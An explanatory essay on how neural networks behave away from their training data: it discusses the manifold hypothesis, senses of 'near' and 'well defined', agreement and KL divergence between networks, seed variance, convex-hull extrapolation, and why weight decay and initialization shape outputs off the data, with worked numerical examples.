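# How neural networks behave away from their training data, and how the choice of test inputs shapes comparisons between networks

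## What training fixes in a neural network, and what comparing two networks involves

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives good answers on a collection of examples. Those examples cover only a small part of the possible inputs, but the function gives an output for any input. A network trained to sort photographs of animals will also label an X-ray, a page of text or television static as some animal.

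Researchers study how networks behave on inputs unlike their training data for two related reasons. First, networks in use receive such inputs, sometimes because someone has made them on purpose. Second, checking whether two networks behave the same requires choosing a set of test inputs, and the result can depend heavily on that choice.

### A network as a function

A neural network takes a list of numbers as input. In MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, which a network receives as a list of 784 grey levels from 0 to 255. The input space is the set of all such lists, including those that don't form a recognizable image. A digit classifier takes one of these lists and returns ten scores, called logits, one for each digit. Its top answer is the digit with the highest score.

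A neural network computes its output from its input in layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) calls the rectified linear unit (ReLU) a popular choice of function for networks with many layers. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

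A network small enough to work out by hand might look at two pixels, with brightnesses x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and report which is brighter, the left or the right. Give it two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Let the logit for "left" be 2h₁ and the logit for "right" be 2h₂. For the input (0.9, 0.1), h₁ is 0.8 and h₂ is 0, so the logits are 1.6 and 0. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. This gives 83% for "left" and 17% for "right".

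A digit classifier with 100 hidden neurons works the same way, but with 79,510 adjustable numbers instead of twelve. The arithmetic also works on inputs that make no sense. For (1,000, −40), a pair of brightnesses that no camera produces, the small network returns logits of 2,080 and 0, which correspond to a probability of almost 1 that the left pixel is brighter.

### Training and held-out data

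Training needs examples with correct answers and a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the network is on one example. For classification the usual loss is cross-entropy, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives as −Σ zᵢ log yᵢ. The yᵢ are the network's probabilities, and zᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct answer. In the two-pixel example, the loss is 0.18 if the correct answer is "left" and 1.78 if it is "right".

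Training reduces the average of this loss over the training examples. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of examples, computes which direction to move each weight to lower the loss on that batch, moves every weight a little that way, and repeats with the next batch. Training also changes the outputs on other inputs, because the same weights produce them, but the loss doesn't measure how good those outputs are.

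A low training loss could come from memorising the examples, so researchers hold back some labelled data and measure the error on it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) explain in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that this held-out error estimates the expected error, which is the average error over everything the data source might produce. The estimate is sound if the held-out data played no part in building the model, are independent draws from a single distribution, and are numerous enough.

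The condition that training and test data come from a single distribution is easy to break. MNIST exists partly because an older collection took its training digits from employees of the American Census Bureau and its test digits from high-school students. MNIST's makers mixed the two. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on the resulting 10,000 test digits, or about 13 mistakes. That is an excellent result for digits of this kind, but it gives no information about how these methods behave on static, because static has practically no weight in the average that the test estimates.

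### Why two training runs end with different weights

Training starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both, so training the same design on the same data with a different seed produces different weights.

Some of that difference has no effect on what the networks compute. For example, swapping the two hidden neurons in the two-pixel network, along with their connections, rearranges the weights but leaves every output the same. So different weights do not prove that two networks behave differently.

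Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, looked for differences beyond such reordering. They copied an image classifier early in its training, altered one copy slightly, and trained both copies on identical data in identical order. Altering a single weight was enough to make the copies reach separate solutions, meaning that the training loss rises and then falls along the straight line between their weights. Rearranging the neurons to line the copies up did not remove the rise. Kwok and colleagues take this as a sign that the functions themselves differ, though they allow that a better method of lining up the copies might have removed the rise. The same alteration had much less effect when made later, only 0.5% of the way through training.

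Comparing the networks' answers is a more direct check. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained a network repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was about 91.7% nearly every time, but two runs with nothing held constant gave different top answers on 8.0% of the test images. Fixing the order of the data reduced this only to 7.9%, while fixing the starting weights reduced it to 5.7%. With both fixed, runs on an ordinary processor (CPU) gave the same top answer on every test image. Runs on the graphics processors (GPUs) that most people use for training still disagreed on 3.7%, because the hardware's arithmetic varies slightly from run to run.

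Training runs with different random seeds seem to produce about equally good networks. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found pairs of seeds whose accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set differed by more than 1%, but argues that almost all of the gap is due to chance in which images the test set contains and would not carry over to new images. Other properties vary much more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured certified robustness, which counts the inputs for which there is a proof that small alterations cannot change the network's answer. Its standard deviation was 28.8% across ten seeds, while the paper cites a standard deviation of 0.1% across 50 seeds for accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

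Even showing that average scores are equal takes more runs than people usually make. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, point out that failing to find a difference is not evidence that there is none. They reconsidered a comparison that used two runs each of two training methods for detecting unfamiliar images. The score was the chance that a detector ranks an unfamiliar image above a familiar one. Showing that the methods matched to within 0.01 would have taken about twelve runs of each, even if the methods were identical. With two runs of each, the chance of showing this was about 3%.

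### How little of input space the data occupy

Each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit image can take 256 values, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible images. The training set contains 60,000 of them.

A network that can read a digit can presumably read one a shade darker, so we could count not only the training images but also every image that differs from one of them by at most ten grey levels in each pixel. Each training digit has up to 21⁷⁸⁴ images in this neighbourhood, roughly 4 × 10¹⁰³⁶. All 60,000 neighbourhoods together still fill less than one part in 10⁸⁴⁶ of the space.

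Almost all other possible images look like static. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) note in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* that pixels drawn uniformly at random hardly ever form a meaningful image. Real digits vary in more orderly ways. A 7 can lean, thicken or lose its crossbar, and each change alters many pixels together.

The manifold hypothesis is a geometric version of this idea. As Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025) state it in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, the hypothesis is that data in a space of *p* dimensions lie on or near a smooth surface, called a manifold, of some lower dimension *d*. For example, locating a point in a room takes three numbers, but locating a point on a rolled-up sheet of paper in that room takes only two. Here the intrinsic dimension, *d*, is 2, and the ambient dimension, *p*, is 3.

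For digits the ambient dimension is 784, but researchers have to estimate the intrinsic dimension. Pope and colleagues did this using the distances between neighbouring images. Doubling the radius around a point takes in about twice as many neighbours on a line, four times as many on a sheet, and 2ᵈ times as many in *d* dimensions. Their estimates for MNIST ran from 7 to 13, depending on how many neighbours they used. For ImageNet photographs, which have 150,528 numbers each, the estimates ran from 26 to 43. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites work that compressed each MNIST digit into five numbers and still reconstructed it accurately, so the intrinsic dimension of MNIST may be lower than Pope and colleagues estimated.

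The exact number of dimensions matters less than how far it falls below the number of pixels. Even if the surface has 13 dimensions, 771 independent directions lead off it at each digit, and natural digits hardly vary along them.

The manifold hypothesis is an approximation, and Pope and colleagues themselves call it controversial. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, 2022) found that image data fall into disconnected pieces of differing dimension, which a single surface cannot capture. "The data manifold" is best read loosely, as the thin region, in one or more pieces, that natural data lie on or near.

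### Scoring the match between two networks

To compare two networks by their behaviour, a researcher chooses probe inputs, runs both networks on them, and scores how well the outputs match. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) call this functional similarity in their survey of the available scores, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. They distinguish it from similarity in the inner layers, which can be low even when the outputs match. Many functional scores can be computed without access to the weights.

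The simplest score is agreement, the share of probe inputs on which both networks give the same top answer. It ignores confidence. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes confidence into account by comparing the full sets of probabilities. If the first network assigns probabilities *p* to the classes and the second assigns *q*, the divergence on one input is

KL(p‖q) = Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

It is zero when the two networks' probabilities are identical, and it grows when an answer has a high probability under the first network but a low probability under the second. Averaging it over the probe inputs gives a single score.

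Suppose two networks, A and B, have to tell 3s from 8s, and the probe inputs are three images.

| Image | A: "3", "8" | B: "3", "8" | Same top answer | KL(A‖B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.20 | yes | 0.037 |
| 2 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.60 | no | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.60, 0.40 | yes | 0.459 |

For the first image, the sum is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.106 − 0.069. The networks give the same top answer on two of the three images, or 67%, and the average divergence is 0.192. Image 3 has by far the largest divergence, even though the top answers agree, because A is nearly certain and B is not. The divergence also depends on the order of the networks, and the average rises to 0.434 with B first. Researchers who want a score that doesn't depend on the order often use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each network's probabilities with the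 average of the two.

Two accurate classifiers must agree on most test inputs, however little else they have in common. If each makes 13 mistakes on 10,000 test digits, they can differ on at most 26 of them, so they agree on at least 99.74%. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each run was wrong on about 8.3% of images, so two runs could disagree on at most about 16.7%. They disagreed on 8.0%, nearly half of that maximum, which makes the runs look much less alike than "92% agreement" would suggest.

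The agreement score can be more informative when the networks are less accurate. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on only 200 digits, and it got about 85% of the test digits right. They then trained a second network to imitate the first one's outputs on a far larger collection. The two networks gave the same top answer on over 99% of test digits. Two unrelated networks of that accuracy could agree on as few as 70%, so the second network had learned most of the first one's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

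Agreement and average divergence are both averages over the probe inputs, and their formulas don't specify which inputs to use. For example, two digit classifiers might give the same top answer on all 10,000 held-out digits but different top answers on half of 10,000 noise images, with each grey level picked at random. Their agreement would be 100% on the digits, 50% on the noise, and 75% on the two sets pooled. The pooled figure depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the networks.

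Picking each pixel's grey level at random is the same as drawing evenly from all 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, so 50% is also a fair estimate of agreement over the whole input space, where digits are too rare to shift the average. But these classifiers were built only to read digits. If they agree on every held-out digit and differ on half of all noise images, it is unclear whether they should count as the same.

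## What "well defined" and "near the training data" can mean

The claim that a network's outputs are well defined only near its training data is true under some meanings of "well defined" and "near" and false under others. "Well defined" has at least four meanings, and "near" has at least five. The distinctions matter when two digit classifiers differ only on noise, because the claim can be used to justify ignoring that difference.

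### Four senses of "well defined"

In mathematics, a function is well defined if it gives exactly one output for each input it accepts. A trained network is well defined in this sense for every input, even nonsensical ones such as the brightnesses (1,000, −40) in the two-pixel example.

People who call a network's answer to a strange input undefined may mean that the training data do not determine it. To check this directly, we would have to take every network of some design that fits the training data, run each one on the input, and see how much their outputs differ. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) formalizes this idea as extrapolation uncertainty, which is the worst performance, on any input within a distance δ of the training range, among models that are perfect inside that range. It is zero when δ is zero and grows with δ. It also depends on which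 models are candidates. If any function is allowed, the data determine nothing beyond the examples, because a function can fit every example and return anything elsewhere.

A third meaning is that the output is stable across seeds, so retraining gives the same answer. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) measures instability as the average disagreement between training runs on inputs from the data distribution. Stability is much easier to test than whether the data determine the output, since two runs are enough to start with. However, runs can agree because they share an architecture, even where the data don't determine the output. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice* (2022) compared decision boundaries, the borders in input space where the top answer changes. Repeated runs of one architecture gave very similar boundaries, while changing the architecture visibly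 changed them.

Finally, "well defined" can mean that there is a correct answer for the network to match. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) represents this with an oracle, a function that returns the true answer for an input. The oracle depends on the task, not on the network or the examples collected. For example, if the task is to label photographs as cat or dog, a photograph of a frog has no correct answer.

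The data can also determine a wrong answer. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink helped predict the labels in the training data, so the best-scoring networks would all use it. Their answers could be stable across seeds but still unreliable on unmarked skin.

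### Noise, an ambiguous digit and a new camera

The four senses give different verdicts on some simple cases.

| Case | Gives an output | Determined by the data | Stable across seeds | Has a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A digit classifier shown noise | yes | hardly | not guaranteed | no |
| The same frozen classifier run twice on that noise | yes, the same one | hardly | not tested | no |
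| An ambiguous digit | yes | the probabilities, but perhaps not the top answer | the probabilities, but perhaps not the top answer | sometimes |
| A photograph from a new camera | yes | partly | varies | yes |

No MNIST training image is noise, so the loss never measures the classifier's output on noise. That output may still vary little from one noise image to another. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice* proves that if an output between 0 and 1 changes slowly enough as the pixels change, its value on an image of random pixels is almost certainly close to its median. One network could therefore classify nearly every noise image as a 3. The proof doesn't determine the median, so a network trained from a second seed could just as consistently classify noise images as 8s.

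Neither answer would be correct. A developer might want the classifier to refuse noise, or to give all ten digits equal probability, but ordinary digit labels don't express that requirement. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that we cannot expect a classifier trained only on its own classes to recognise inputs from outside them.

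Because its weights are fixed, a frozen classifier gives the same output each time it runs on the same noise image, apart from possible rounding differences in the hardware. An untrained network with fixed random weights would do the same, so repeatability is not evidence that the training data influenced the output.

With an ambiguous digit, the data may determine the best probabilities without determining the top answer. Suppose the training set contains 100 copies of a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9, and 60 of them are labelled 4. If the network gives "4" a probability *p* and "9" the rest, its average cross-entropy on these copies is −0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.6, so the data determine a best output even though the labels disagree. If the labels were split evenly, the best *p* would be 0.5, and two networks trained from different random seeds might give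 "4" probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48. The KL divergence between their outputs would be only 0.003, but their top answers would differ.

Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric. It comes from the labels themselves, so more data would not remove it. The uncertainty about noise is mainly epistemic, which *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure* (2021) describes as arising when finite training data do not determine the ideal outputs everywhere.

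An image that looks ambiguous can still have a correct label. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) generated images of curves with a program that also computed whether each curve crossed itself. Their classifier labeled 98.75% of test images correctly. Of the images it mislabeled, 53% were extremely close to the point where the correct label changes, compared with 6% of images in general.

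A new camera can change how a photograph looks without changing what it shows. Guérin and colleagues imitated such a change by brightening CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. The correct answers stayed the same, although Guérin and colleagues question whether the labels still fit the most washed-out images. Training plainly still influenced the outputs at a factor of 2, but much less at a factor of 4. How much networks trained from different seeds differ on such images is a separate question. D'Amour and colleagues include a change of instrument among the shifts worth testing, and they found that networks that differed only in seed and had equal held-out scores could behave very differently on shifted inputs.

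### Four ways to measure "near"

Researchers often call inputs unlike the training data "out-of-distribution". In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal say the term is ambiguous and split it into four types. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) argues that for most tasks "distribution" should refer to the labels. For a cat-or-dog classifier, a cat photographed with a new camera would then be in-distribution, while a frog would be out-of-distribution. Other definitions are based on the inputs themselves.

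The most direct measure of nearness is pixel distance. To get the Euclidean distance between two images, we square the difference at each pixel, add up the squares and take the square root. If a handwritten 1 is a white stroke 20 pixels tall and 2 wide, moving it one pixel sideways changes 40 pixels from black to white or back, a distance of 255 × √40, or about 1,613. Adding a bar of 16 white pixels at the top turns the 1 into a 7, but the distance is only 1,020. A different digit can therefore be nearer than the same digit moved slightly. Adversarial images are also near by this measure. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) found that the distance from an MNIST image to a wrong answer varied less across five seeds than across images.

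We can also call an input near if the training distribution gives it a high probability density. Density can mislead in high dimensions. Suppose each input consists of 784 numbers drawn independently from a standard bell curve. The density is highest where all of them are zero, but nearly every input lies about √784 = 28 units from that point, so the densest point is unlike a typical input. For photographs, the density is also unknown and has to be estimated with a fitted model. Zhang and Wischik report in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that using low density under such a model to detect unfamiliar inputs has failed in deep learning. They argue for comparing the densities that two distributions give to the input.

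The distribution of training inputs is easier to know when developers add the randomness themselves. A diffusion model trains on real images with known amounts of noise added, then generates images by removing noise in steps. Nearly all of its training inputs at a given step lie in thin shells, each at a fixed distance from a rescaled training image. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that a model trained on ImageNet left these shells early when generating images, so most of the inputs it processed were ones that its training would hardly ever have produced.

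"Near" can also mean on the data manifold, but the manifold of natural images is larger than the region any training set covers. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of training photographs that show birds in nature and test photographs that show them in a street. Both kinds are natural images and so lie on the manifold, though the street scenes may be very rare in the training distribution. It is also hard to tell where the manifold ends. Kindermans and Staats point out that lenses and file compression leave marks on photographs, which is one reason they switched to curves generated by a known program.

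The last of these measures uses a second network, called a discriminator. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained a small discriminator to distinguish training inputs from test inputs. Their score is the average probability it assigns to a test input being from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the discriminator can't tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Kang and colleagues used the score to show that a network's outputs tend to approach a constant as its inputs become less like the training data.

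The score rates a whole set rather than a single image, and it can pick up differences that don't matter for the task. If every test photograph had a date stamped in the corner, a discriminator could reach 1 even if the stamp had no effect on the classifier. Similarly, Kindermans and Staats confirmed that a classifier could learn to distinguish two families of curves, yet a network trained on one family was right 98.75% of the time on that family and 98.72% on the other.

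### The convex hull, interpolation and extrapolation

In the fifth sense, an input is "near" the training data if it lies inside the data's convex hull. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is usually a triangle. Many writers define interpolation as predicting inside the hull of the training data and extrapolation as predicting outside it, and they expect interpolation to be more reliable. According to *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024), Courrieu proposed the hull in 1994 as the region in which to trust a neural network.

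Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, new inputs almost never fall inside the hull. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of training inputs, so none of its pixels can be brighter than the brightest value of that pixel in the training data. If a corner pixel is black in all 60,000 training digits, a new digit with a grey speck in that corner lies outside the hull. The same limit applies to every weighted sum of pixels, and each extra dimension adds more ways for a new input to fall outside.

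Bárány and Füredi proved a theorem in 1988 about points drawn uniformly from a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the convex hull of *N* earlier ones tends to 1 if *N* is above 2^(d/2)/*d*, and to 0 if *N* is below it. For 784 dimensions, the threshold is about 10¹¹⁵ points. A set of 60,000 points is enough for only about 42 dimensions.

Digits have a low intrinsic dimension and don't fill a ball, but this doesn't necessarily make new digits more likely to fall inside the convex hull of the training data. A circle, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but the hull of any finite set of points on it is a polygon, and every other point on the circle lies outside that polygon. In simulations, Balestriero and colleagues found that the number of examples needed for new points to fall inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat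 space containing the data. The number grows exponentially with that dimension, even when the data lie on a one-dimensional curve that bends through the whole space.

Real images behaved the same way. As Balestriero and colleagues used larger patches from the centre of each image, the share of test patches inside the training hull fell exponentially, becoming negligible well before the patches reached full size. They also tried the 512 features that an ImageNet-trained network computes from each image. With 10 features picked at random, 95% of MNIST test digits fell inside the hull, compared with 52% for 20 features and 14% for 30. For ImageNet photographs, the figures were 90%, 26% and 1%. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* also found test images well outside the hull, both in pixels and in a network's 64 final features.

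If extrapolation means leaving the hull, then a classifier that reads 99.87% of MNIST's test digits correctly is extrapolating on practically all of them. The common saying that neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly can't be right in this sense. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is a poor guide to performance and call for better definitions. (They also warn of an unrelated usage, in which a network is in the "interpolation regime" when its training loss is zero.)

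*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) still uses the older sense, predicting that language models will fail catastrophically on tasks whose parameters lie outside the hull of their training examples. The hull might mark a useful boundary for an experiment with two or three parameters, such as a voltage and a resistance. But nearly all of a language model's full inputs would fall outside it, including those for tasks the model does well.

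Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, defends the idea that networks interpolate, but in a different space. He trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the 128 numbers in a classifier's last hidden layer. Compressing them to eight numbers, and sometimes to four, preserved the classifier's accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In these small spaces nearly all test images lay inside the training hull. With 16 numbers only about half did, though the images and the classifier were the same, so whether an image is inside the hull depends on how it is represented. Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compression can hide whether a point is inside the hull. No corner of a high-dimensional cube lies in the hull of the others, but common methods for drawing data in two dimensions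 made many corners look as if they did.

Bonnasse-Gahot also found that, in the 16-number space, distance to the nearest training example predicted the classifier's correctness better than hull membership did. This supports a looser idea of interpolation as staying close to training examples, provided we measure closeness in the network's learned representation rather than in pixels. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, thinks both sides are probably right, since most predictions are extrapolation by the hull test but close to interpolation along the manifold.

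The five senses of "near" sort the earlier cases as follows, with ordinary held-out digits added for comparison. The entries describe typical cases.

| Inputs | Small pixel distance | Inside the hull | High density | On the manifold | Discriminator score near 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out digits | often | almost never | yes | yes | yes |
| Ambiguous digits | often | almost never | lower | yes | not as a separate set |
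| Photographs from a new camera | varies | almost never | lower | yes, broadly | often not |
| Noise | no | almost never | no | no | no |

### Which senses the claim needs

An output can be "well defined" in three senses. The first is that the network produces an output at all, which it also does far from the training data. The second is that the input has a correct answer. This depends on the task, not the network, and it can also hold away from the training data, as when a photo from a new camera still has a correct label. The third is that the training data determine the output, and only this sense concerns training. It can be partly tested by comparing networks trained with different random seeds. If two runs disagree on an input, the data and the training method together did not determine the output. If they agree, the data may still not determine it, because the architecture may be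 the reason for the agreement.

The best candidate for "near" is how likely the training distribution is to produce the input. We can't calculate this for a single photograph, but we can draw a set of inputs in the same way as the training data, or deliberately draw one differently. The hull can't be the right sense, because networks agree on almost all held-out digits, which lie outside it. Adversarial images make pixel distance doubtful. Guérin and colleagues mention a definition that counts a set of images as out-of-distribution if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. This is clear, but it would make a claim about poor performance far from the data true by definition, so we need a standard that we can apply without looking at the network's answers. Teney and colleagues point out that two models can give identical predictions on every natural input and still differ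 off the manifold, which is another reason to expect trouble there.

On this reading, training data constrain a network's outputs much more on inputs that the training distribution would plausibly produce than on inputs it would rarely or never produce. This is interesting only if we compare networks that training could realistically return, because among all conceivable functions, those that fit the training data can give any output on a new input, even a held-out digit.

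## The argument that training leaves distant outputs open, premise by premise

The usual argument that training data constrain a network only near those data has three premises.

1. The training loss depends only on the network's outputs at the training inputs.
2. Many functions that the network can represent share those outputs but differ elsewhere.
3. Nothing else in training chooses among these functions.

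If all three premises hold, training does not determine the network's outputs away from the training data, and two runs may well end with different ones. The premise about the loss is true almost by definition, and it is easy to prove that many functions fit the data. The premise that nothing else determines which of these functions training produces is false as it stands, so the dispute is mostly about how much the rest of the training process affects the result.

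### The loss and the functions that fit it

Cross-entropy uses only the training examples' labels and the network's probabilities on those examples. Developers often add cropped or mirrored copies of the training images, but this only lengthens the list of training inputs. Many also use weight decay, which pulls all the weights a little towards zero at each step. Weight decay doesn't depend on any output, so it is one of the things that might determine which function training produces among those that fit equally well.

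The two-pixel network, which reports whether the left or the right pixel is brighter, can illustrate how many functions fit the same training data. Suppose we add a third hidden neuron, h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3), and add 3h₃ to the logit for "right". Real pixel brightnesses lie between 0 and 1, so two of them sum to at most 2. This makes h₃ zero for every real pair and leaves the network's answers to them unchanged. For the impossible input (1,000, −40), however, h₃ is 957, which raises the logit for "right" from 0 to 2,871. That exceeds the logit of 2,080 for "left", so the network's nearly certain answer changes from "left" to "right".

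Gradient descent alone would never remove this neuron. Its output is zero on every training example and stays zero if its weights change slightly, so the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights is zero. The weights therefore keep their initial values, which depend on the random seed.

This proves that such functions exist, but not that training often produces them. With a linear model, we can work out what training produces.

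### The linear case

A linear model has no hidden neurons. It multiplies each number in the input *x* by a weight and adds up the results, which we can write as w·x. If the loss on a training example is half the squared error, one step of gradient descent on an input xᵢ with target yᵢ is

w ← w − η(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The expression in brackets is a single number, so each step adds a multiple of a training input to the weights. After any number of steps, the total change is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it lies in the span of the data, which is the set of all such sums. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) points out that the same holds for a broad range of losses, because a different loss changes only the number in brackets.

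If there are fewer examples than weights, the span can't fill the whole space, so some directions are orthogonal (at right angles) to every training input. We can split the weights into a part in the span and an orthogonal part, w⊥, and split any new input the same way. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) shows that gradient descent leaves w⊥ at its starting value throughout training.

Now suppose that two runs, A and B, both fit the training data exactly. Their weights must match within the span, because fitting the data fixes w·xᵢ for every training input and therefore for every weighted sum of them. Their outputs on a new input *x* differ by

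(w⊥ᴬ − w⊥ᴮ)·x⊥

where x⊥ is the part of *x* orthogonal to the data. If the input lies in the span, the gap is zero.

Suppose each starting weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.0316. The difference between two such weights has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.0316, or 0.0447. If x⊥ has length 10, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.447. For a model that should output 0 for one class and 1 for another, a typical gap is then nearly half the distance between the classes.

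We can check all this by hand with two weights and one training example. If the input is (1, 1) and the target is 1, every training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its starting value.

| Starting weights | Final weights | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (2, 2) | Output on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.1) | (0.7, 0.3) | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| (0, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) | 1 | 2 | −0.2 |
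| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2 | 0 |

All three runs give the same output for (2, 2), and would for (2,000, 2,000), because both inputs are multiples of the training input. Their outputs differ for (1, −1), which is orthogonal to the training input. So for a linear model, the direction in which an input departs from the data matters more than the distance.

### Inductive bias as an objection

The last row of the table starts from zero, so its weights have no orthogonal part to preserve. Any other run that starts from zero and fits the data will end with the same weights, whatever order it takes the examples in. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, shows that these weights are the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights among all those that fit. In the table, the sums are 0.58, 0.52 and 0.50. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit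 Bias* (2024) describes the other solutions, of which there are infinitely many, as the minimum-norm one plus any vector orthogonal to the data.

With weight decay, training ends near the same solution from any starting point. With a decay strength of λ, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ before adding the correction from the data. The orthogonal part receives no correction, so it shrinks. If η is 0.1 and λ is 0.01, each step leaves 99.9% of it, and 5,000 steps leave 0.7%. The typical gap of 0.45 falls to 0.003. Weight decay also slightly worsens the fit, since both weights in the two-weight example settle near 0.4975 rather than 0.5. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the general result that, for a small λ, gradient descent ends close to the minimum-norm solution regardless of where it starts, and the remaining distance is at most proportional to λ.

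Among the functions that fit the training data, the architecture and training method can make some more likely to be learned than others. This tendency is called inductive bias. Deep networks show signs of a shared bias. An adversarial example made for one network often causes errors in another, and outputs far from the data often follow regular patterns.

Stability across seeds doesn't mean that the data determine the outputs. Suppose the second number in the two-weight example is recorded in units a tenth the size, so the training input becomes (1, 10). The minimum-norm weights are now 1/101 and 10/101, and they still fit the example exactly. The input (1, −1) becomes (1, −10), and the output on it is −0.98 instead of 0. Changing the units adds no information about the task, but it changed this output more than changing the starting weights did.

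### From linear models to deep networks

Deep networks can't use the simplest remedy, which is to start every weight at zero. In a ReLU network, every hidden neuron would then output zero and no weight would receive a gradient, so the network couldn't learn from its inputs. The weights therefore need random starting values, which influence the input features that hidden neurons respond to.

D'Amour and colleagues analysed a case halfway between a linear model and a deep network. Its first layer keeps its random starting weights, and training changes only the second layer, which is a linear model of the first layer's outputs. They used the minimum-norm fit, so once the seed has fixed the first layer, the data and the fitting rule fully determine the second, but different seeds still gave very different functions. In the limit of many neurons and many examples, two such networks have the same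 error on the training distribution, but their functions are nearly as different as that error allows. For any one network, adding a particular small shift to every input roughly tripled its error, while the same shift hardly affected a network with a different random first layer.

When all the layers train, part of the linear argument still applies exactly. The gradient for a first-layer weight is the value of its input pixel multiplied by a number that depends on the rest of the network. If a corner pixel is black, with value zero, in every training digit, the gradient for the weights attached to it is always zero. Without weight decay, those weights keep their random starting values, which then determine whether a grey speck in that corner of a new image raises or lowers the input to each hidden neuron.

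How much the starting weights matter overall depends on the training method. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and varied the scale of the random starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5. With plain stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate, networks at every scale exceeded 99.5% accuracy on the training images, but accuracy on test images ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 hardly changed this spread. Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, reduced the spread to 4.3 percentage points. A well-tuned standard recipe, with a higher learning rate, weight decay and altered copies of the images, reduced it to zero and reached 94.2% accuracy.

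Das and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay with the product of its strength and the sum of all the learning rates used. In a linear model, the share of the orthogonal part that survives is about *e* raised to minus this product. When the product was about 0.94, which would leave 39% in a linear model, the spread in test accuracy was still 17.4 points. When it was about 4.7, which would leave 0.9%, the spread fell below one point. The linear calculation therefore gives a fair idea of how much decay is needed, although they treat their formulas as organising principles rather than theorems about deep networks.

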